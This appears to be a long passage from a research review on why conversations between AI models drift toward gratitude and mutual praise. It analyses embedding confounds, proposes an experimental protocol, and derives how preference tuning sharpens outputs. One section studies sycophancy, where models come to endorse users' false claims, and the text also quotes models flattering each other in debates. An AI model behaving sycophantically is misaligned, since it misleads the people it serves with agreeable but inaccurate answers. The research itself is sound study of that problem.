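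The table's last column may not be a reliable measure of convergence. It shows that the spread across topics had shrunk by the end for three models and grown for five. But the spread at turn 1 was identical to four decimal places for six of the eight models, so it probably describes the shared opening messages, which all followed a similar template. Comparing full replies with those short messages could make the spread appear to grow.

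Topic-centering is a bigger problem because it can make convergence on a theme look like growing variety. If a model ended all 20 debates with the same thank-you note, the raw embeddings would be identical, but subtracting 20 different topic averages would spread them out. If the model instead stayed on topic in every debate but always wrote in the same style, its centered embeddings would nearly coincide, so the method detects a consistent style. To measure themes, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis without centering.

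#### How one model pulls another

For mixed play, Ko and Geiping drew a line for each topic from model A's final position in self-play, s_A, to model B's, s_B. If A ends at m when it debates B, its partnerward pull is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

α is 0 if A has not moved along the line and 1 if it has moved as far as B's usual ending. The average α was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, with the other models in between. Ko and Geiping describe Haiku as resistant and GPT-4.1 nano as malleable, but GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini.

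Random variation also raises the pull, because s_A appears in both factors of the numerator. If A and B behaved identically and every ending varied at random, α would average about 0.5 even with no influence between them. Replacing the mixed run with a second self-play run would show how much of the pull is noise. Haiku's result is still convincing, because its endings vary more than those of several other models and yet its pull is the lowest.

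Model A's dominance over model B is B's pull toward A minus A's pull toward B. Haiku's dominance was positive in all five of its pairings, including 0.54 against Nemotron and 0.51 against GPT-4o mini. Its score of 0.04 against Qwen could easily be chance.

Pair contraction is the percentage by which two models' endings are closer in mixed play than in self-play. It averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, which include Qwen and Grok in both orders. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart. Averaging over topics before measuring the distance would have given 44% and reversed the sign of dominance in 7 of the 17 pairings. Some contraction is unavoidable because two replies in the same debate respond to the same remarks, unlike replies from separate debates.

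Most of the movement was sideways rather than along the line. Off-axis drift, the sideways movement divided by the length of the line, averaged 0.82. To see how much of this the partner caused, Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed ending with the same model's self-play ending on another topic. Drift was still 0.75, so the partner accounts for little of it.

#### Controls, traits and stances

Ko and Geiping repeated self-play with both copies in a neutral "discussant" role, and repeated some debates with three random seeds. In both cases, each model again occupied a separate region of the plots. The pattern of contraction was also similar with a second encoder. The regions are therefore unlikely to come from the assigned sides or one unusual run, but the conversations still started from the same openings.

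A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how the models argued. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen), and its partners did so more with it than in self-play. Partners' flattery increased most when they were paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen. In a debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up praising each other's dedication and giving thanks for an "enriching exchange".

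Across all the conversations, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1, and positivity rose from 0.16 to 0.48. This is some of the better evidence for a shared mood, because the debates began on 20 ordinary subjects and half of the speakers had instructions to disagree. However, the scores come from a single judge and show a change of tone more than a change of theme.

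Stances did not converge in the same way. After each turn, the models rated their agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. In the neutral role, each model settled at its own level, with Grok more supportive and Haiku below the midpoint. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen softened their stances, whether for or against, and some GPT debaters switched from opposing to supporting. Grok remained strongly supportive. Two debaters can therefore sound increasingly friendly while still disagreeing.

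### Confounds

#### Style and theme

Embeddings from semantic similarity models mix what a text is about with how it is written (*Focus On Facts*, 2026). Style alone can identify a model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that embedding models, after further training, could tell with very high accuracy which model had written a text. Separate clusters for Claude and GPT may therefore reflect sentence rhythm and formatting, even if their themes are the same.

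Paraphrasing every reply in a neutral style would only partly help. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) found that substantial traces of the original model survived paraphrase. The paraphrasing model would also add its own habits. A simpler check is to take replies by several models on several known topics and see whether the encoder puts replies on the same topic closer together than replies by the same model. If replies by the same model are closer, the encoder is unsuitable for measuring themes. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) develops a similar comparison for French and English texts.

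#### Length

Replies in self-conversation often shrink from paragraphs to a single emoji, and length alone can change an embedding measure. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. With DeBERTa, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the comments and their authors stayed the same. The rise was even larger with BGE, an encoder trained to compare sentences, and only mpnet's scores stayed nearly flat.

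A researcher had reported that conservatives' comments in a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release. To check the result, the researcher and colleagues replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of its subject, author or date. This placebo reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals.

Text length may be only part of the reason embeddings crowd together. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that they did so much more when a longer text joined unrelated sentences than when it repeated one sentence. A reply that touches on many subjects may therefore look typical of the whole collection.

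Some corrections to embeddings distort the measurement. Liu and Shu reanalyzed an experiment in which writers who had seen an AI's idea wrote more similar stories. When they subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the resulting vectors to equal length, the effect reversed with all three encoders they tried. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the embeddings uncentered and comparing only texts of similar length.

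#### Shared prompts

A closing question can supply a theme, just as an opening prompt can. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) presented DeepSeek V3 with 1,000 long conversations from a public collection, each followed by a request to "deeply feel into" the part of itself that was most alive. The answers formed five clusters.

A commenter suggested trying a very different final question, since the clusters might come from the question rather than the model. Some clusters also reflected the input. About a fifth of the conversations were nearly pornographic, and one cluster was "sensual". In any case, an experimenter who wants to know a conversation's theme should label what the model writes during it.

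### A protocol

A convincing test would use about 100 unrelated first messages, such as a question about bicycle gears, a complaint about a landlord and a request to explain a chess opening. None should mention AI, feelings or freedom. Each message should start two separate 40-turn conversations, so that the experimenter can compare conversations that began with different messages to conversations that began with the same one.

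| Distance between different openings at turn 40 | Distance between repeats of one opening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| large | small | each opening leads to its own ending |
| large | large | the conversations wander apart |
| small | small | the conversations converge |

A flat fitted line can lead readers to mistake the case in the middle row for an ideal attractor. The distances at the first model-written reply can serve as a baseline for what counts as "large" or "small".

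The same conversations should then be used to test every stage of one model family: the base model, the SFT version, the preference-tuned version and the finished model. This is possible with Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues generated text from its checkpoints, all at temperature 0.6, and removed the models' reasoning before measuring anything. Both choices also suit conversations. Because base models are not trained on the chat template, all versions should first write a plain transcript with speaker names. Running the tuned versions again with the template would show how much the format matters.

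At every turn, the experimenter would compute the uncentered distance, the Vendi score and the spread of topic labels, and repeat the first two with a second encoder. Two judges from different developers should label each reply without seeing the model's name or the earlier turns. The experimenter would also use each transcript's compression ratio to detect loops, and would separately report the results from before and after a loop begins.

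The embedding results should be reported with a length-only placebo, which replaces each reply with one of equal length from another conversation and turn. Once replies shrink to a few emoji, there may be no early replies short enough to swap in, and the embedding results should end at that point. The margin of error should come from resampling openings rather than replies, because the 40 replies in a transcript are not independent. Even with 100 conversations, an observed rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 21%.

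To test whether a conversation returns to its earlier themes after an interruption, the experimenter copies each transcript at turn 20 and, in one copy, replaces the next message with an unrelated question, such as one about capital gains tax. Two other copies continue undisturbed, so that the experimenter can measure how much conversations diverge by chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and found that two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

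Kaplanski also distinguishes a brief detour from a lasting departure. Telling them apart requires at least two measurements after the interruption, such as at turns 23 and 40. A conversation still on gratitude at turn 23 never left it, so only conversations that first took up the tax question can count as returning. The measurements should cover only what the models write, because including the inserted question would show a change of topic even if the models ignored it. The amount of history available to the model must also stay fixed, because in Kaplanski's experiments inserted text had much more lasting effects when the model kept the full history than when old text dropped out.

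The model may return to gratitude because the earlier thanks are still in its context. To test this, the experimenter also needs fresh conversations that open with the same tax question and run for the same number of turns. If 60% of the interrupted conversations return to gratitude and only 15% of the fresh ones reach it, the history explains most of the return. If both rates are about 60%, the model reaches gratitude just as often without the earlier thanks.

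## How preference tuning narrows a model's answers

In the two-theme example, sharpening could raise gratitude's share of a chain well above its prior probability. Preference tuning may be why a model would sharpen its choices. The exact solution to its standard objective turns small differences in what raters like into large differences in what the model writes.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

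Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all possible answers y. As before, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why this is the best choice, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

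β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. This makes π* the target of preference tuning, and a better training algorithm only brings the model closer to it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They conclude that under common settings the target itself is narrow, so a model that matched it perfectly would still lose variety.

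### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Dividing the solution for answer A by the solution for answer B removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model sets exp(r(A) − r(B)) equal to the odds p/(1 − p). Tuning therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The tuned odds are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model writes A about 98% of the time.

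Slocum and colleagues prove this result for two answers and show that it holds for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. The table shows how often the tuned model would write A for other values of p and β, if the reference model is equally likely to write either answer.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
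| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.01, the low end of the usual range, it almost always gives the majority's answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

The same thing happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four the same probability and β is 0.1, the tuned model recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

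The tuned model's answers still depend on the reference model. If the reference model writes A only 1% of the time, a 60% preference for A at β = 0.1 raises that to about 37%. An answer that the reference model almost never gives needs a larger reward advantage to become common.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the average reward, the objective's other term, and says the penalty only opposes the narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the penalty as a safeguard and proves that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability.

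These accounts can be reconciled because they all concern the same kind of solution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider training without any penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model that maximizes reward gives that answer every time. So the penalty does preserve some variety, but very little at its usual strength. In the 80/20 case at β = 0.1, the less popular answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, which satisfies the proof but means a user would almost never see it.

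A stronger penalty has a drawback, because β also controls how closely the model must stick to the reference model. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers but the reference model favors one of them 90/10. The rewards are equal, so the tuned model also splits 90/10, whatever the value of β. Xiao and colleagues therefore argue that the tuned model inherits the reference model's biases even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences practically disappear.

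GX-Chen and colleagues find the same problem with verifiable rewards, where ties are common because every correct answer scores 1. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by a standard method 45% of the time, by an unusual one 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Training removes the failures but keeps the 9-to-1 ratio between the methods, so they end up at 90% and 10% even though both earn the same reward.

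Even a tiny difference in reward can decide the outcome. At a β of 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues mention, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. They show that the usual alternative, which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, also tends to have narrow targets under common settings.

### Typicality bias

The narrowing above comes from favoring whatever most raters prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a preference for familiar text that raters may share on almost any subject. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of these tendencies on preference data "typicality bias."

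To measure how typical an answer is, they use its log-probability under a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. They then write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them. Tuning then just raises the reference distribution to the power 1 + α/β, which is sharpening in exactly the sense used earlier. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. Two equally good answers that the reference model wrote 60% and 40% of the time now have weights of 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, so the split becomes 77/23.

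Ties of this kind are common in open-ended writing, where many answers can be equally good, such as different jokes about coffee. A more accurate reward model would not help, because raters really do have this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the bias can remain even when the reward is estimated perfectly, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove it.

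#### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating, or about a 59% chance against an otherwise equal answer.

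They also looked at four other preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood in 54–62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. GPT-4 made the judgments in one dataset, UltraFeedback, so AI judges may share the bias. But this second test did not hold correctness constant, and correct answers may be more probable.

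Even the HelpSteer estimate could partly reflect real quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in how clear or complete they are. For answers of equal length, the estimate also has to be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues used the average per token. The table shows what an estimate of 0.57 implies.

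| Length of answer | Power at β = 0.1 | Power at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 1.57 |

Without the correction, the power at β = 0.1 would be 6.7. The bias is probably real, but it may have little effect on long answers unless the KL penalty is very weak. It should most affect short replies, such as one-line jokes and farewells.

### Similar answers from different models

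If tuning sharpens models toward typical text, it should also make different models more alike, since developers train base models on much the same writing. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river in 60% of their metaphors for time. The chance that both choose the river is 36%. If tuning raises each model's share to 77%, that chance rises to about 60%.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of similarity in more than 70 models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, selected 100 of them, and had each model answer each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. They then measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings.

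A single model's answers to the same question were very similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to any of the questions. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and several other identical phrases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

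#### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject, a vocabulary and a rough length. They looked instead at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of same-question pairs scored above 0.8. So the models do repeat ideas, but the raw similarity scores exaggerate how much.

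They also checked the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Claude Fable 5 labeled the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from the original project. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. In 750 new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rivers appeared in 81%. With this correction, the example looks narrower because it has one dominant idea instead of two. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

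Nobody has yet compared the models with people on these questions. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might repeat one another too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the chat template alone can also reduce variety.

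#### When reward models separate equally good answers

In the second part of their study, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores tracked the ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training therefore overvalues some of those answers.

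Part of the drop is a statistical effect. Human ratings vary little among answers rated nearly the same, so the correlation would fall even if the reward model were no less accurate. Still, under the exact solution, spurious differences in reward can have a large effect. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 between two equally good answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 148, which would narrow the model's answers in a way no rater intended.

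### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

Some narrowing is desirable, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. If one answer is better and each rater recognizes it only 60% of the time, a model that gives it 98% of the time has corrected the raters' mistakes. Raters disagreed about 37% of the comparisons in one dataset they used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, favoring the majority's choice cancels out individual errors, as a vote does. In their tests on mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium ones. More varied versions of the model did better only on hard problems, when they had many attempts.

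This defense works where there is a right answer. There is no right answer to whether a conversation should turn to gardening or gratitude, so a small majority for gratitude does not show that gardening is a mistake.

Slocum and colleagues also say that when people are indifferent between two synonyms, the optimal model would pick one nearly every time. This is too strong for an exact tie, which leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, but exact ties are rare in a finite set of comparisons. If chance gives one synonym 52% of the votes, a model that started from an even split will, after tuning, use that synonym 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01.

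### How close training gets to the solution

The exact solution describes a model that has trained until no further improvement is possible. Real training stops much earlier and adjusts the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't set each probability separately. The RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives two examples of training that followed the formula loosely. In the first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, the developers set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. A program raised β when the model moved too far from the reference model and lowered it when the model stayed too close. A more recent run, with verifiable rewards, set β to zero. With β = 0, the exact solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but the divergence in that run rose for a while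 and then fluctuated.

The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping training early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the model is still moving toward a biased target. A limit on the total divergence may still allow a large shift in a particular choice, since moving one choice from 50/50 to 98/2 adds only about 0.86 bits of divergence.

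Some finished models come close to certainty. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the odds in favor of that option were more than a million to one, which is about what the exact solution gives for an 80/20 preference at β = 0.1. The match may be a coincidence, since the study traces the problem to instruction training in general. Mode collapse is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models gave more varied answers than the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

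### From one prompt to many

Mode collapse does not bring different topics closer together, as in the earlier example of bakery names and tax summaries. The exact solution applies to each prompt separately, and typicality bias favors whatever is typical for that prompt. The examples in Zhang and colleagues' study fit this. Asked for a joke about drinking, a model kept giving the same pun about scientists who don't trust atoms. Given the opening line "He was still in the building", it kept writing about a detective pursuing a suspect.

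A measurement by Schaeffer and colleagues supports the same point. When they compared answers to different questions, two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, and two from different models had a similarity of 0.109, so sharing a model made almost no difference. In self-conversation, by contrast, GPT-5.2 and Claude received similar invitations and ended on very different subjects. The difference between the models is either too small to see in single answers or not captured by this measure, which mostly reflects the subject.

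To explain convergence, preference tuning must therefore favor something after many different prompts, and there are at least two ways this could happen.

Some rater preferences may not depend on the subject. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm answer to an equally useful neutral one, whether the question is about bicycle gears or tax law. If the reference model is warm 25% of the time and β is 0.1, the tuned model would be warm 95% of the time on both subjects. This could produce a common mood, but it would not by itself turn a conversation about gears into one about consciousness.

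The other possibility is a stock reply that fits almost anywhere. Sharpening acts on whole answers, not themes, so it favors a theme with one standard wording over a theme that people express in many ways. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, the reference model gives "Thank you, this has been wonderful" a probability of 10% and each of 90 different remarks about the subject a probability of 1%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises the thank-you to 53%, and cubing them instead raises it to 92%.

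Early in a conversation about gears, when the user asks a specific question, a useful answer would usually be rewarded far more than a pleasantry, so the model is unlikely to give a stock reply. Once the question has been answered, the possible replies are closer in usefulness, and small preferences for warmth or familiar wording have more influence on which one the model gives.

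## What reward models favour, and whether it matches the themes

When two copies of a model talk with no task or question to answer, a reward model's small preferences, such as for kind words, agreement or offers of help, could decide which reply scores higher at every turn. If reward steers long conversations, the themes they end on should resemble these preferences.

### Scoring every one-word answer

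Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every token in the vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built from Google's Gemma 2, so a complete ranking is feasible. They noted that no major AI lab had released its own reward model, so they used ten open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most from the top twenty of the public leaderboard RewardBench.

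Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, one built from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and also gave high scores to "connection", "opportunity" and "unity". The lowest-scoring items were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based model.

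"Bliss" and "unity" recall the endings of Claude's conversations, but they were scored as answers to a question that asked for something great. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones, so reward models don't favor cheerful words in every context.

The researchers also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens in a starting string to raise its score. One answer to a question about the best thing ever ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", and several contained emoji. The question had not called for friendliness, so this suggests that warmth earns reward by itself. But these searches used only one reward model, and the KL penalty would keep a tuned model away from such ungrammatical text.

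The reward models often disagreed. Christian and colleagues had them rank about 7,500 topics from a website where visitors rank things in pairs. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65%. Five models put "unconditional love" first, but one put "sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors' favorite, "universe", ranked 320th on average among the reward models. The comparison with people is rough because the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures with the topics. Still, emotional ideas ranked much higher with the reward models than with the visitors.

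Reward models also tended to score common words higher, much as typicality bias would predict. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Part of this is because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A bias toward common words is therefore plausible, but it is inconsistent across models when the question is positive.

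### Values inherited from the base model

The same developer trained the "love" and "freedom" models on the same comparisons, so the raters' preferences cannot explain the difference. A reward model normally starts as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it keeps that language model's biases. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and sorted the words using two dictionaries from psychology. One dictionary separates words about agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), from words about communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). The other covers five kinds of moral concern.

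For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did, a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But communion words ranked high in both groups. They took an average of 5 of the top ten places in the Gemma-based models and 3.7 in the Llama-based ones, where agency words took 2.3.

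The same split appeared in the probabilities that pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave these words before any SFT or preference tuning. To compare the chat versions across the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues gave each token the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps words that neither model would write from dominating the result. In the main comparison, "Freedom" came first out of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" came second to last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

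Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that it took roughly 100,000 to overcome the gap.

More data does not always remove the difference. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built from Gemma, and they still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

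A developer who builds the chat model and the reward model from the same base could therefore apply the same bias twice. Suppose the reference model writes about love 60% of the time and freedom 40%, and the reward model inherits a small preference for love, scoring it 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, tuning raises love's share to 80%. Someone who compared the model before and after tuning would attribute the increase to preference tuning, even though the reward model's preference for love came from pretraining.

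### Agreement, warmth and length

The best-understood preference is for agreement. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to the tuning objective to calculate when preference tuning makes it more common. If the reference model agrees with a false claim with probability p, tuning changes that probability by

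p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the total from the exact solution. For example, if the reference model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correcting answer, tuning at β = 0.1 raises agreement to about 40%.

Agreement can rise even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 0.5, for an average of 0.05. If agreement is 20% before tuning, it falls to 19% after tuning at β = 1. Tuning at β = 0.1 is stronger and shifts more probability to the few highest-scoring answers, so agreement rises to 59%.

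The formula holds for any yes-or-no feature of an answer, including whether it thanks the other speaker. The factor p(1 − p) is zero for anything the reference model never writes, so tuning can make Sanskrit blessings more common only if that model already had some chance of writing them.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Raters may choose agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

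To measure the bias, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Open reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. In another test, they had an SFT model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favored it and rarer on the others. A version of the model tuned by reinforcement learning agreed with false claims more often than the SFT version.

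So reward models still score correction higher in most cases where the user is wrong. But when a model talks to itself, there is often no factual error to correct, and agreeing then doesn't reduce accuracy.

The evidence on warmth is less direct. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons and found that the models' decisions depended more on supportive framing and safety in context than on isolated words. Length and other features had weak effects individually but mattered in combination. Earlier work cited by Christian and colleagues (2025) attributed the long answers of tuned models to reward models, and found a length bias even after researchers balanced the training data.

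Flattery is harder to connect to reward scores. Ko and Geiping measured it in the replies of finished models, so their results don't show whether it earned reward during training. Agreement also varied widely in their self-play debates: Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.84 and Grok 4.1 scored 0.12. Preference tuning evidently doesn't make every model agreeable, at least in a debate.

### Which themes fit?

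#### Gratitude and affirmation

A reward for warmth and agreement fits the thanks and mutual praise in Claude's conversations well. It also fits what two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, said in the magazine interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman said that when copies of Claude finish discussing a subject, they become grateful for the discussion and then move into the bliss state. He thinks fine-tuning teaches models to steer conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction, and that repeating this 50 times leads to mantras and spiral emoji.

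Fish was more puzzled, because Claude has many tendencies and this one dominated so consistently. The manic joy in the conversations also eventually gave way to calm, whereas steady amplification of one preference should have continued in the same direction. A reward for length is an especially poor explanation for the nearly blank messages at the end, which are better explained by the rule that each copy must keep replying.

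Tuning also doesn't seem to give models a brighter view of the world. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The Instruct version, which had been through SFT and preference tuning, scored significantly lower on all three. This is only one pair of models, but it is evidence against a general push toward optimism. It isn't evidence against a reward for a warm manner, because a model can be kind to its conversation partner while rating the world as dangerous.

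#### Consciousness and self-reflection

Talk of consciousness is harder to explain by these rewards. A model could reply warmly to another AI by asking about its work instead. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, and that undoing its effect makes them more likely to. If preference tuning applies similar pressure, it would be an unlikely cause of conversations about being conscious.

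That pressure could still help explain conversations about doubt. Claude Mythos Preview's most common topic was uncertainty about its own experience, which a model can discuss at length without claiming to have experiences. But nobody seems to have measured whether reward models favor this kind of doubt, or whether they favor the comments on the conversation itself that distinguished Claude Haiku in Ko and Geiping's debates.

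#### System-building

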